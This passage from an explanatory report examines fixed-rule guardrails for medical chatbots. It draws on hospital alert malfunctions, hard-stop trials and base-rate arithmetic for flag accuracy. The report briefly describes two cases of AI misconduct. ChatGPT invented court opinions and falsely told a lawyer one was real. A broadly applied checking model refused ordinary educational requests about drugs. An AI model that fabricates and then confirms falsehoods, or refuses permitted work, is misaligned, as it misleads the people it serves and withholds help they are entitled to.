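The lower figure is more defensible because the other 18 points come from patients who received the drug only before the allergy entry, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction that led to it. Even the 52% rests on the assumption that patients tolerated the drug, because the researchers checked only whether they had received it, not what happened afterwards. Still, a hospital could write a fixed rule, with no learned component, that doesn't flag a drug if the patient has taken it since the allergy entry without a recorded reaction.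 Légat and colleagues describe more complex systems that use such information, including earlier doses and allergy test results.

Mistaken allergy entries are hard to correct. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance although their skin tests had been negative. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 again had a penicillin allergy entered without good reason. A chatbot that reads medical records will receive these entries as facts. One that relies on patients' accounts may do worse, since many people call any bad experience with a drug an allergy.

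### What a fixed rule can express

A fixed rule compares a fact with something that a person wrote down beforehand, such as a limit, a list, a table of forbidden pairs or an official register. Outside medicine, a rule can check whether a suggested pension contribution exceeds the year's tax limit, provided someone updates the limit every year. It can also check whether a court decision exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for filing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Looking up each citation in a database of decisions would have shown that the opinions did not exist.

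The same lookup would pass a real court decision that doesn't support the lawyer's argument. A tax rule can compare an income with a threshold, but it can't determine whether someone is an employee or a contractor, because that depends on weighing many details of how they work.

In medicine, the main gap is the missed diagnosis. Suppose the patient with the sore knee also mentions that the joint is hot and swollen and that they have a fever. These can be signs of an infected joint, which needs hospital treatment the same day. The model recommends rest and an ordinary dose of paracetamol. The reply contains no forbidden pair and no excessive dose, so it passes every rule described so far. A rule for fever with a hot, swollen joint would catch this mistake, but rule writers can cover only the combinations they have thought of, and they would need a great many rules.

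A misread test causes a similar problem. A rule can flag a potassium level above 5, but if the model describes an abnormal heart tracing as normal, the rule receives "normal" as its input and flags nothing.

A passing verdict can therefore mean that the reply satisfied the relevant rules or that there were no relevant rules. A designer can at least make the system distinguish the two. In *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Gárate, Chausa and colleagues (2026) specify a system that either recommends a class of antibiotics or abstains. It records one of five reasons for abstaining: missing information, a risk it can't quantify, conflicting signals, an explicit exclusion, or remaining ambiguity. They accept that such a system will abstain in many cases. The framework has no results from patients, and it covers one narrow decision.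 A general health chatbot built this way would abstain on most questions, including the one about the hot knee, although in that case it would be right to abstain and send the patient to a clinician.

### Rules that look at the patient

Two studies from 2026 provide evidence about what a medication check needs to cover. Language models made the checks in both studies, so the results don't measure how well fixed rules perform.

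Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*, argue that a check of the prescription alone can't work, because the same dose of ibuprofen can be fine for one patient and dangerous for another. They built 5,001 fictional cases covering 87 common medicines. Each case pairs a prescription with a 20-field patient profile, including other medicines, allergies, organ function and pregnancy. The guardrail has to mark which of 17 kinds of risk, such as a drug interaction or a kidney problem, are present, and the prescription counts as safe only if there are none. About half of the safe cases look risky at first sight.

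Off-the-shelf models made little use of the profiles, since removing them hardly changed the models' accuracy. Khosravi and colleagues then trained models on the cases with and without the profiles, keeping the training otherwise identical. Including the profiles raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points and sharply reduced false alarms. On drugs that they hadn't seen in training, the best models still missed about 2–4% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7–12% of safe ones.

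A fixed rule can be patient-specific, as the kidney rule above shows. The paper presents its results as a case for a patient-specific check instead of a fixed rule, but they count only against rules that ignore the patient. The main comparison is between language models, so it doesn't show how a conventional rule base would do with the same twenty fields. A rule base might do well, since the cases came from interactions and limits documented in two drug references, which it could also contain. The trained models have an advantage when a drug is new, because a rule base can't check a drug until someone adds it.

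Real records would also be harder for both kinds of check, because the profiles are clean tables and a language model wrote the cases. When Khosravi and colleagues tested their trained models on data from real patients, the models detected most of the hazards, but only 27–41% of the risk categories they flagged were correct by the study's rough labels.

### Rules that fire on the wrong task

A check can also go wrong by covering too many kinds of conversation. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a chain of language models that answers clinicians' questions. They tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from conversations with clinicians, in which a model grades the answers against written criteria. One component checks drugs against the patient's condition. Its table of dangerous combinations includes loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, with fever, anti-inflammatory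 drugs with bleeding in the gut, and certain blood-pressure drugs with pregnancy. If a clinician asks for help translating a leaflet that recommends loperamide to a feverish patient, the system should refuse or add a warning in the patient's language.

The table is part of about 150 lines of instructions to a language model, although it looks like a rule base. The model determined whether an entry applied, so this was a learned guardrail that used a hand-written list.

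When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied the check to every type of task, the score fell by 13.8 points in a test of 50 cases. The model began refusing educational requests that merely mentioned drugs. It should have helped, for example, to draft talking points for a conversation with a colleague who believes that vaccines cause autism. Limiting the check to outputs that someone would act on, such as a translated prescription or a discharge leaflet, fixed the problem. The limited check raised the score by 2.2 points across all 525 tasks and by 5.0 on the tasks designed to provoke unsafe answers.

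Neither figure is precise. The paper reports a sampling error of about 7 points for a 50-case score, and a different change that gained 3.4 points on 50 cases lost 2.5 on the full set. The 13.8-point drop is large enough that the broad check probably did lower the score, but the true drop could be quite different in size. The 2.2-point gain is about as large as the sampling error on the full set. The score measures the quality of answers, not harm to patients.

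The explanation is convincing even if the numbers are rough, and it applies to fixed rules too. If a patient asks why people on warfarin shouldn't take ibuprofen, a rule that fires whenever a reply contains both names will block the answer. The warfarin rule above avoids this by firing only when the reply *recommends* the drug, provided the extraction step can distinguish a recommendation from a mention.

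### Rules that stop working

A rule that works when it is installed can fail later even if nobody changes it. The best-documented examples come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces four failures there using firing logs, source code and old backup tapes.

The first involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. An alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent test. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code and never triggered the alert, but it wouldn't have fired for them in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly,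 as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started. One of the researchers noticed the problem by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration. By then, an estimated 9,774 alerts had failed to fire.

The second was a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead. Somebody, apparently by mistake, added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status to the rule. They left the required values blank, which made both conditions false for every child, so the rule stopped firing. It stayed off for 850 days, and the hospital missed an estimated 176,708 alerts. The number of children affected is much smaller, since one child can trigger the same alert many times. The log where staff were supposed to record changes had no entry for the mistake or its correction.

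The other two failures produced too many alerts. A software update meant only to tidy the code led the system to recommend mammograms and cervical smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. After a server restarted, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes stopped listing any drug as one that prevents blood clots, so for 19 days doctors received reminders to prescribe aspirin or a similar drug to heart patients who already took one. Users reported both problems almost at once, but no such reports came in about the two rules that had stopped producing alerts.

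Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. The most common contributing causes were software upgrades and changed codes, each mentioned 18 times. Eighteen respondents had little or no confidence that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents volunteered from a mailing list, so these shares are a poor guide to hospitals in general, but the survey shows that the problem wasn't confined to Boston.

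Later research has mostly collected more cases. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classifies 68 malfunctions from 14 American health organisations:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake in building a correctly designed rule | 14 |
| Mistake in the design | 11 |
| New code or drug, rule not updated | 10 |
| Defect in the record software | 10 |
| Error in moving a rule between computer systems | 7 |
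| Change in the values or units a rule expects | 6 |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 |
| Alert text that doesn't match the rule | 3 |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 |
| Shared component changed for another rule | 1 |

Of these 68 rules, 37 had never worked correctly. False alerts outnumbered missing ones by 33 to 18, but probably because people notice them more. Users reported 37 of the malfunctions, and they are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. In one case, a hospital's link to an outside service that assessed imaging orders failed for four days, and nobody complained about the missing alerts.

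More recent work suggests these problems have persisted. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* reported in October 2025 that a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure had eight malfunctions, mostly caused by mistakes in designing and building it. The amount of harm such failures cause is unclear. In *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions*, only 22% of the malfunctions had any description of their possible effect on patients.

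A rule can also become a nuisance when the hospital around it changes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of these, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, rose sharply in April 2023. The hospital's panel of more than thirty experts didn't recognise it. The alert had begun as a tool for infection-control staff, and someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors. Technical staff found no logic errors or recent changes, but the rise coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19. The rule had no owner, so nobody was responsible for checking whether it still made sense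 under the new policy.

Chatbot guardrails can fail for all of these reasons and for at least one more, a change in the model's wording. If a new version of the model starts writing "an over-the-counter anti-inflammatory" where the old one wrote "ibuprofen", a rule that depends on drug names will fire less often although nobody has changed it. Operators also can't rely on users to report the failure. Doctors who expect a warning may notice that it is missing, but a patient at home doesn't know it exists.

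### Keeping a rule base in order

The standard way to catch accidental changes is a regression test. The maintainers keep a fixed set of cases with known correct results and rerun the whole set after every change, including cases for rules they didn't mean to touch. Gárate and colleagues propose such a set for their antibiotic system. Each invented case tests one mechanism, and the expected result may be a recommendation or an abstention. Any difference from the previous run points to a change in the rules, the cases or the testing procedure.

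A regression test with a two-year-old who had no lead result would have caught the lead-screening error immediately. The amiodarone failure would have been harder to catch, because a stored test patient from before 2009 would have carried the old code and continued to trigger the alert. The test needed a patient with a fresh prescription, entered through the hospital's current drug list, and someone had to run it after another team changed another system. Wright and colleagues recommended in 2016 that hospitals test rules in the live system after every change or major upgrade, and that someone other than a rule's author do the testing. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System*, which describes a set of rules for checking diagnosis codes in Korea, shows how a second person can help. A colleague of the original developer worked with the rules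 independently, and found and corrected several errors in their descriptions.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote, so hospitals also monitor how often each rule fires. To estimate the missed alerts in Boston, Wright and colleagues fitted a simple model to the days when a rule was working:

expected alerts on a day = a + b × date + c × weekend

b measures the gradual growth in use, "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise, and c measures the drop on those days. The shortfall is the expected total minus the actual total, which for amiodarone was 33,293 − 23,519 = 9,774. The researchers made this calculation afterwards, but a hospital can run a similar one every day and investigate large gaps. Automated monitoring of this kind caught the four-day failure of the imaging service, when a rule that normally fired over 1,000 times a day stopped firing.

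Monitoring works best for sudden changes. The amiodarone alert declined so gradually that a daily comparison might not have raised suspicion for a long time. A rule that was wrong from the start has no normal rate to compare with, and such rules made up more than half of the 2018 collection. To catch these, hospitals can run a new rule in silent mode, where the software records when the rule would have fired without showing an alert. Staff interviewed for the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said this helped them judge a rule's firing rate and accuracy before deciding whether to use it. A chatbot operator could easily do the same with stored conversations, and repeat the test for the whole rule base whenever the underlying model changes.

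Some rules should be removed because they duplicate another rule, serve a policy that has ended, or fire thousands of times for every useful warning. Légat and colleagues recommend reviewing the rule base as medical knowledge changes, for example by polling experts on which rules are still useful. Removing a rule can be difficult. Of the eight Mayo Clinic alerts that consistently produced the most overrides, the panel attributed four to regulatory requirements. A hospital can't waive those requirements, but it can change who receives the alerts and when. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend giving each alert an owner in the clinical department that uses it, which would also settle who has the authority to switch it off.

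## Blocking, rewriting, warning or handing over to a person

When a reply breaks the rule about warfarin and ibuprofen, the rule base returns a verdict and nothing more. The developer has to decide in advance what the software then does with the reply. For the patient with the sore knee, the usual choices look like this:

| Response | What the patient sees | If no staff are on duty |
|---|---|---|
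| Block | A fixed message in place of the reply | No difference |
| Repair | A corrected reply, after a longer wait | No difference, unless the repair fails |
| Warn | The advice to take ibuprofen, plus a line about blood thinners | No difference |
| Dismissible flag | A notice to click past before reading the advice | No difference |
| Escalate | A message that a pharmacist will reply | No answer until someone comes on duty |

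### What each response costs

Blocking uses the fewest resources of the four options. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes two ways the company's guardrail product can withhold content. It can replace the whole text with a prewritten message or mask the offending part. Masking suits personal details such as names, but a reply that recommends a drug is useless if the drug's name is masked. A prewritten message appears at once and can't introduce a new error, but the patient gets no answer to the question and, if every rule uses the same message, can't tell what was wrong.

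Repair sends the reply back to the model with an explanation of the fault. In the loop described in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the software sends the model its original reply, the facts extracted from the conversation and the rules that the reply contradicts, and requests a new version. It checks each new version and repeats the process until one passes or it reaches a set limit, typically two to five rounds. If none passes, AWS suggests either blocking the reply and showing a fallback message or returning the best attempt with a warning. In a medical service, the second option would send patients advice that the operator already knows breaks a rule.

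The loop makes people wait. Chatbots normally display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but according to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the toolkit can't do this when set to repair replies. If each check took 14 seconds, as the extraction step did in the mental-health guardrail of Lyu and colleagues, a reply that needed two repairs would go through three checks, taking 42 seconds in total. A repaired reply can also pass without being safe. A model told not to recommend ibuprofen might switch to naproxen, which carries much the same danger with warfarin, and the second check will catch this only if naproxen is on the list. Guardrails AI also offers corrections made by code instead of the model. These are quick but clumsy. For example, deleting the sentence that names ibuprofen could leave "take it with food" behind.

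Adding a warning takes almost no effort and keeps whatever was useful in the reply, but it also leaves the bad advice in place. A warning makes most sense when the patient has information that the software lacks. For example, "Don't take ibuprofen if you take warfarin or another blood thinner" lets patients who haven't listed their medicines work out whether the warning applies to them. If the warfarin is already on record, there is no reason to show the recommendation together with a warning against it.

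A dismissible flag, which hospitals call a soft stop, interrupts users but leaves the decision to them, so they can dismiss it without thinking. *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, describes a fatal case. A doctor ordered 375 mg of conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, for a patient who weighed 75 kg. That is 5 mg per kilogram, a suitable dose for a different formulation of the drug but more than three times the maximum for this one. A pop-up appeared with an instruction to verify that the dose didn't exceed 1.5 mg per kilogram. The doctor dismissed it by pressing Enter, and the patient died within three hours of receiving the drug. Checking the dose required the doctor to do the arithmetic, although a rule could have compared 375 mg with the limit of 112.5 mg.

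Some hospitals make users give a reason before they override an alert. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022) studied one in Jeddah in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*. They counted 11,350 alerts of the most serious grade in four months, including 350 for combining an anticoagulant with an anti-inflammatory drug. To override one, a doctor or pharmacist had to pick a reason from a list. The response rate was 100% only because the system required a response. The same list served every type of alert, so a doctor could answer an interaction warning with "side effect, not allergy", and a compulsory reason therefore shows little more than that someone selected an option.

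Escalation is the only response that brings in new judgment, and it takes the most staff time. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and a pharmacist needs five minutes for each case. If the guardrail escalates 1% of conversations, the pharmacists have a little over eight hours of work a day. The most cautious policy that Lyu and colleagues tried escalated 86% of health questions. At that rate, the pharmacists would have more than 700 hours of work a day. Reviewers also make mistakes. In the amphotericin case, a pharmacist checked the order, misread it as the other formulation, and got a specialist's approval to dispense that one.

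The software also needs instructions for when no reviewer responds. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes a program that can pause for hours, days or indefinitely while it waits for approval, and that cancels the action if a person rejects it or time runs out. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, lets the developer choose whether an unanswered request counts as approved, skipped or cancelled. It recommends approval when the output is low-risk and delay would cause problems, and cancellation when a step is critical. Neither suits the patient with the sore knee, because advice that has broken a safety rule isn't low-risk, and cancellation leaves the patient without a reply. A medical service also needs the option of sending, after a stated time, a fixed message that names the danger and tells the patient where else to ask.

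### The near-hard stop in Philadelphia

Hospitals have tested how forcefully software should interrupt clinicians. A trial by Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested alerts about combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people on warfarin. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so a strong alert should have had a good chance of helping.

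*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the design. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, as was normal practice. In the other group, a pop-up blocked the order, with instructions to discontinue the antibiotic if the clinician wanted to start warfarin, or to phone the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could also override the alert by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems. They did this only seven times, perhaps because the phone call was the only override listed in the alert. The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop", since a determined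 clinician could still get the order through.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group. In the control group, where the software recorded the same events without showing an alert, it happened in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

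The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007 because four of the 52 patients involved in the near-hard-stop group's alerts had received drugs they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the same board had doubted whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

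Strom's explanation, reported in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?*, was that busy clinicians probably got distracted after the alert and never phoned the pharmacy. If so, the trial's main measure counted some of the harm as success, since a clinician who forgot a necessary drug also didn't reorder it within ten minutes. The measure may also have counted some clinicians who followed the alert as failures. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that 78 of the 83 undesired responses in the near-hard-stop group were repeat orders for warfarin. The alert had told clinicians that the warfarin order would go through once they stopped the antibiotic, and some of the 78 orders may have been placed after they did so. The trial clearly shows that the alert changed what clinicians ordered, but it can't show whether patients were better off because, as Strom and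 Schinnar acknowledge, nobody had checked how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed.

David Bates, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital, was especially worried about the antibiotic delays. According to HCPLive, he thought these patients faced a greater risk from waiting for the best drug than from the drug interaction. Penn Medicine went back to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 of its patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

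### Tiers and passwords

A hospital can reserve its strongest interruption for the most dangerous drug pairs. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction database, covering 71,350 alerts over a year. Only one hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, with a hard stop for the most severe. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) described the lower tiers of such a scheme in outpatient practices. The second tier requires a reason for going ahead, and the third only displays information.

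| Alerts that clinicians accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is a result of the software's design, because clinicians can't override a hard stop. It doesn't measure their judgment or show whether any of those patients needed the combination. The 34% rate is more useful because it shows that clinicians overrode about two-thirds of the most severe alerts when they could.

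The moderately severe alerts give a fairer comparison, since clinicians at both hospitals could override them. A slide from a presentation of the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the higher acceptance at the tiered hospital to fewer interruptions and so less alert fatigue. That is plausible, but the study compared two hospitals retrospectively, and other differences in their doctors, patients or software could have affected the result.

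Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan went further and required a password to override any alert for a contraindicated drug pair. The doctor had to contact a pharmacist for a code that changed daily, then enter it with a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, examined a year of these alerts. Many of the 1,449 logged alerts were repeats, some because doctors had pressed "cancel" thinking it would dismiss the alert, found that it had cancelled their order, and started again. After merging repeats for the same doctor, patient and pair, the researchers had 170 cases. Doctors dropped the order in 59 and obtained the password in 111 (65.3%).

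Doctors probably overrode so many alerts because they often had reasons to disagree with the rule. Alert fatigue is a poor explanation, since the hospital had about 550 doctors and each met a new case only about once every three years on average. The most common pair was a statin with a fibrate, two kinds of drug for high blood fats. The combination can damage muscle, but some patients need both. Doctors overrode that alert 35 times and accepted it 8 times. Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded incident from the overridden pairs, but there were only 111 overrides. If 1% of overrides led to an incident, a sample that size would still have none about a third of the time. The study also had no control group, so we don't know how many orders the doctors would have dropped after an ordinary alert.

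TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale systematic review of 32 articles on hard stops. Most studies that measured how care was delivered reported an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Only four compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared rates of adverse events, so the evidence for hard stops over soft ones comes almost entirely from what clinicians ordered or recorded.

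### When to use a hard stop

A simple calculation helps to separate good uses from bad ones. Let p be the share of stopped cases in which the danger is real, and H the average harm that the stop prevents in those cases, beyond what a dismissible flag would have prevented. Let C be the average harm it does in the remaining cases by delaying or withholding something the patient needed. A hard stop does more good than harm if

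p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is twenty times C, the stop is worthwhile when more than about 5% of the cases are truly dangerous. If H and C are equal, more than half of them must be dangerous. Nobody has measured all three quantities for any of the alerts described here, but the formula implies that a hard stop makes sense when the harm is severe (large H), legitimate exceptions are very rare (p close to 1), and people with an exception can get past it quickly (small C).

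Daily methotrexate by mouth meets all three conditions. Patients with arthritis and similar diseases take the drug once a week, and a daily dose can kill them. ISMP cites a study of methotrexate errors that resulted in 25 deaths over four years. Many of the errors were due to daily dosing. ISMP's *Call to Action* reports that harmful and fatal errors continue, decades after the first reports in 1996. The main exception to weekly dosing is cancer treatment, which the software can recognise from the diagnosis. In its 2024–2025 guidance, ISMP recommends a hard stop on every daily order unless the prescriber enters a suitable cancer diagnosis. Where the ordering software can't do this, ISMP suggests removing "daily" from the menu, so that a prescriber who needs it has to contact the pharmacy.

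Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fails the second condition, because hundreds of patients a year at Penn's hospitals received both drugs, some of them appropriately. It arguably fails the third too, since the main way around the block was a phone call that a distracted doctor could forget to make. Strom told Reuters Health, according to HCPLive, that hard stops should be used "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

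Dose limits can meet the conditions if the threshold is high enough. For hospitals that don't reliably record patients' weights, ISMP suggests a "catastrophic dose limit", which is meant to catch only massive overdoses. The same idea would work for a chatbot. A reply that recommends 1,600 mg of ibuprofen a day exceeds the non-prescription limit, but doctors sometimes prescribe more than that, so rewriting the reply or adding a warning is enough. A reply that recommends 16,000 mg a day is wrong for everyone, so the guardrail can always block it.

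If people can override a guardrail, they may come to do so routinely. At Hokkaido, doctors gave "others" as their reason for nearly every override, though the menu listed several specific reasons, and the effect of the Philadelphia alert was fading within six months. But removing the override option doesn't solve the problem, because people find workarounds. In one study in the Yale review, a hospital added a hard stop to a note template to make doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy. They didn't record it any more often, and some avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to keep a hard stop from firing.

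Frequent overrides can also mean that the rule is wrong. When doctors override the statin alert four times in five after contacting a pharmacist, the hospital should consider weakening the alert before making it harder to override. Where exceptions are rare, the override can depend on a fact that someone can check later, such as a cancer diagnosis, instead of a button marked "continue". For pharmacies that handle methotrexate prescriptions from outside systems, ISMP recommends periodically auditing all daily orders to confirm that each had a suitable diagnosis or that the pharmacist clarified the order. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, to reduce the temptation to work around them.

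A patient using a chatbot can't call a pharmacy extension, so the developer has to build a way to resolve a block into the conversation. The simplest way is to ask a question, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner. AWS recommends asking the user to clarify when a message has several valid interpretations.

### The harm a block can do

Blocking a reply can still leave a patient at risk, though developers tend to treat it as the safe outcome because a withheld reply can't contain bad advice. The Philadelphia trial is the closest available test of that assumption, but the people blocked in it were clinicians who could phone a pharmacist. The patient with the sore knee may be asking at ten at night, with ibuprofen in the cupboard. A patient who is told only "Please consult your healthcare provider" doesn't learn that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, and may well take it, which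 the rule was supposed to prevent.

Refusing to answer can do more harm when the person asking has to act. When the diagnostic aid in *Aletheia* refuses to give a newborn's dose of gentamicin, it protects the baby from an invented number, but the health worker still has to choose a dose. Unless the refusal directs them to a dosing table or a doctor they can reach, they may guess. In mental health, a false alarm can replace an ordinary reply with a crisis message. Someone who described a bad week and received a hotline number may be less willing to speak up if things get worse.

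A warning that blocks nothing can still do harm if people follow it when they shouldn't. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* systematically reviewed 69 studies. Most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit, but one reported more surgical infections after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

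Better messages could avoid some of this harm with little extra work. A pharmacist can write a separate message for each rule, and colleagues need to review it only once because the text is fixed. For the warfarin rule, it might say: "If you take warfarin, don't take ibuprofen or similar painkillers, because together they can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist can suggest something safer. If you have black stools or bleeding that won't stop, get emergency help." The message starts with "if" because fact extraction makes mistakes. A patient who gets it but doesn't take warfarin can see that the first part doesn't apply, and won't be harmed.

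## Why rare errors make most flags false

Even a well-written message for the warfarin rule will annoy patients if most who receive it were about to get good advice. The share of flags that are false depends partly on how good the rules are and partly on how rare dangerous replies are.

### From error rates to flags

Three quantities determine what a guardrail's flags are worth:

- Sensitivity, s: the share of dangerous outputs that the guardrail flags.
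- Specificity, c: the share of safe outputs that it leaves alone.
- Base rate, p: the share of all outputs that are dangerous.

Right flags make up a share ps of all outputs. Safe outputs make up a share 1 − p, and the guardrail wrongly flags 1 − c of those. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that point to a real problem, is therefore

PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Suppose a guardrail has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The operator then replaces the chatbot's model with a better one and keeps the same rules. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

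| Per 1,000 replies | Weaker model, 2% dangerous | Better model, 0.2% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 20 | 2 |
| Right flags | 18 | 1.8 |
| Wrong flags | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 3.5% |
| Wrong flags for each right one | 2.7 | 28 |

When the model improves and dangerous replies become ten times rarer, the number of wrong flags hardly changes because nearly all replies were already safe. A reviewer who used to find a real problem in about one flag out of four now finds one in 29, which makes the same rules more annoying.

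Overall accuracy does not show this problem. With the better model, the guardrail gives the right verdict on 95% of replies, but a guardrail that never flagged anything would be right on 99.8%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy for this reason, and also reports how many warnings are right and how many risks the guardrail misses.

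Test sets can mislead too, because they usually contain a far higher proportion of dangerous cases than a real service does. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, just over half of the queries were high-risk, so 94% of Llama Guard's flags were right. With the same error rates, 21% would be right in a service where 2% of queries were high-risk, and 2.6% where 0.2% were. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions by other models, corrects for this by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. It calls a monitor informative if at least 70% of its flags are right at that rate and it misses no more than a quarter of the bad cases. If only 0.2% of cases were bad, about 5% of the flags from a monitor that just met this standard would be right.

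The 27% in the example is in line with hospital experience. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, a systematic review, found PPVs of 20% to 40% for medication alerts, with higher values for alerts that used more information about the patient. The specificity assumed in the example may be too high for a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues' fixed crisis-resource check caught 11 of 13 violations, but only 22% of its flags were right. If only 2% of conversations contained a violation, that share would fall to 3.5%.

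### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

When dangerous outputs are rare, reducing false alarms raises the PPV (the share of flags that are correct) much more than catching the few dangerous outputs the guardrail misses. With the better model, perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV from 3.5% to only 3.9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 6.7%. For half of the flags to be correct, the guardrail could flag only about one safe reply in 550, compared with one in 20 in the example.

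Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The paper assumes a small site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software caught all 20 but also flagged one in 100,000 innocent entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 innocent entries, only about 2% would be real.

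An operator can also raise the base rate by checking only conversations where dangerous replies are more likely. Few replies to the general public recommend a dangerous painkiller, but the share might be much higher among replies to patients who take warfarin and ask about pain. If 20% of those replies were dangerous, 82% of the same guardrail's flags would be right. However, the guardrail would miss dangerous replies to anyone whose warfarin use the software had failed to detect.

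### How rules add up

The 5% false-alarm rate in the example applies to the whole rule base. Suppose it has twenty rules, each of which independently misfires on 1% of safe replies. The chance that a safe reply passes all twenty is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the guardrail flags about 18% of safe replies. With the weaker model, that means 178 wrong flags per 1,000 replies instead of 49. If sensitivity stays at 90%, only 9% of the flags are correct. To keep the total at 5%, each rule could misfire on no more than about one safe reply in 390.

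Rules that rely on the same fact won't be independent. If several of them treat an unknown kidney test result as dangerous, they will tend to misfire on the same patients, which lowers the share of replies wrongly flagged. That share would be 1% if all twenty rules always misfired together, and 20% if no two ever misfired on the same reply, which is barely more than with independent rules.

Each rule also has its own base rate. If a rule targets a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 replies and misfires on 1% of the rest, it produces about 100 wrong flags for every right one, even if it catches every instance of the mistake. Interaction databases that include every conceivable pair of drugs have this problem.

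Acting only when two checks agree has the opposite effect. If two independent checks each had the example's error rates, 87% of their joint flags would be right with the weaker model and 39% with the better one. But the pair would miss 3.8 dangerous replies per 1,000 from the weaker model, compared with 2 for a single check.

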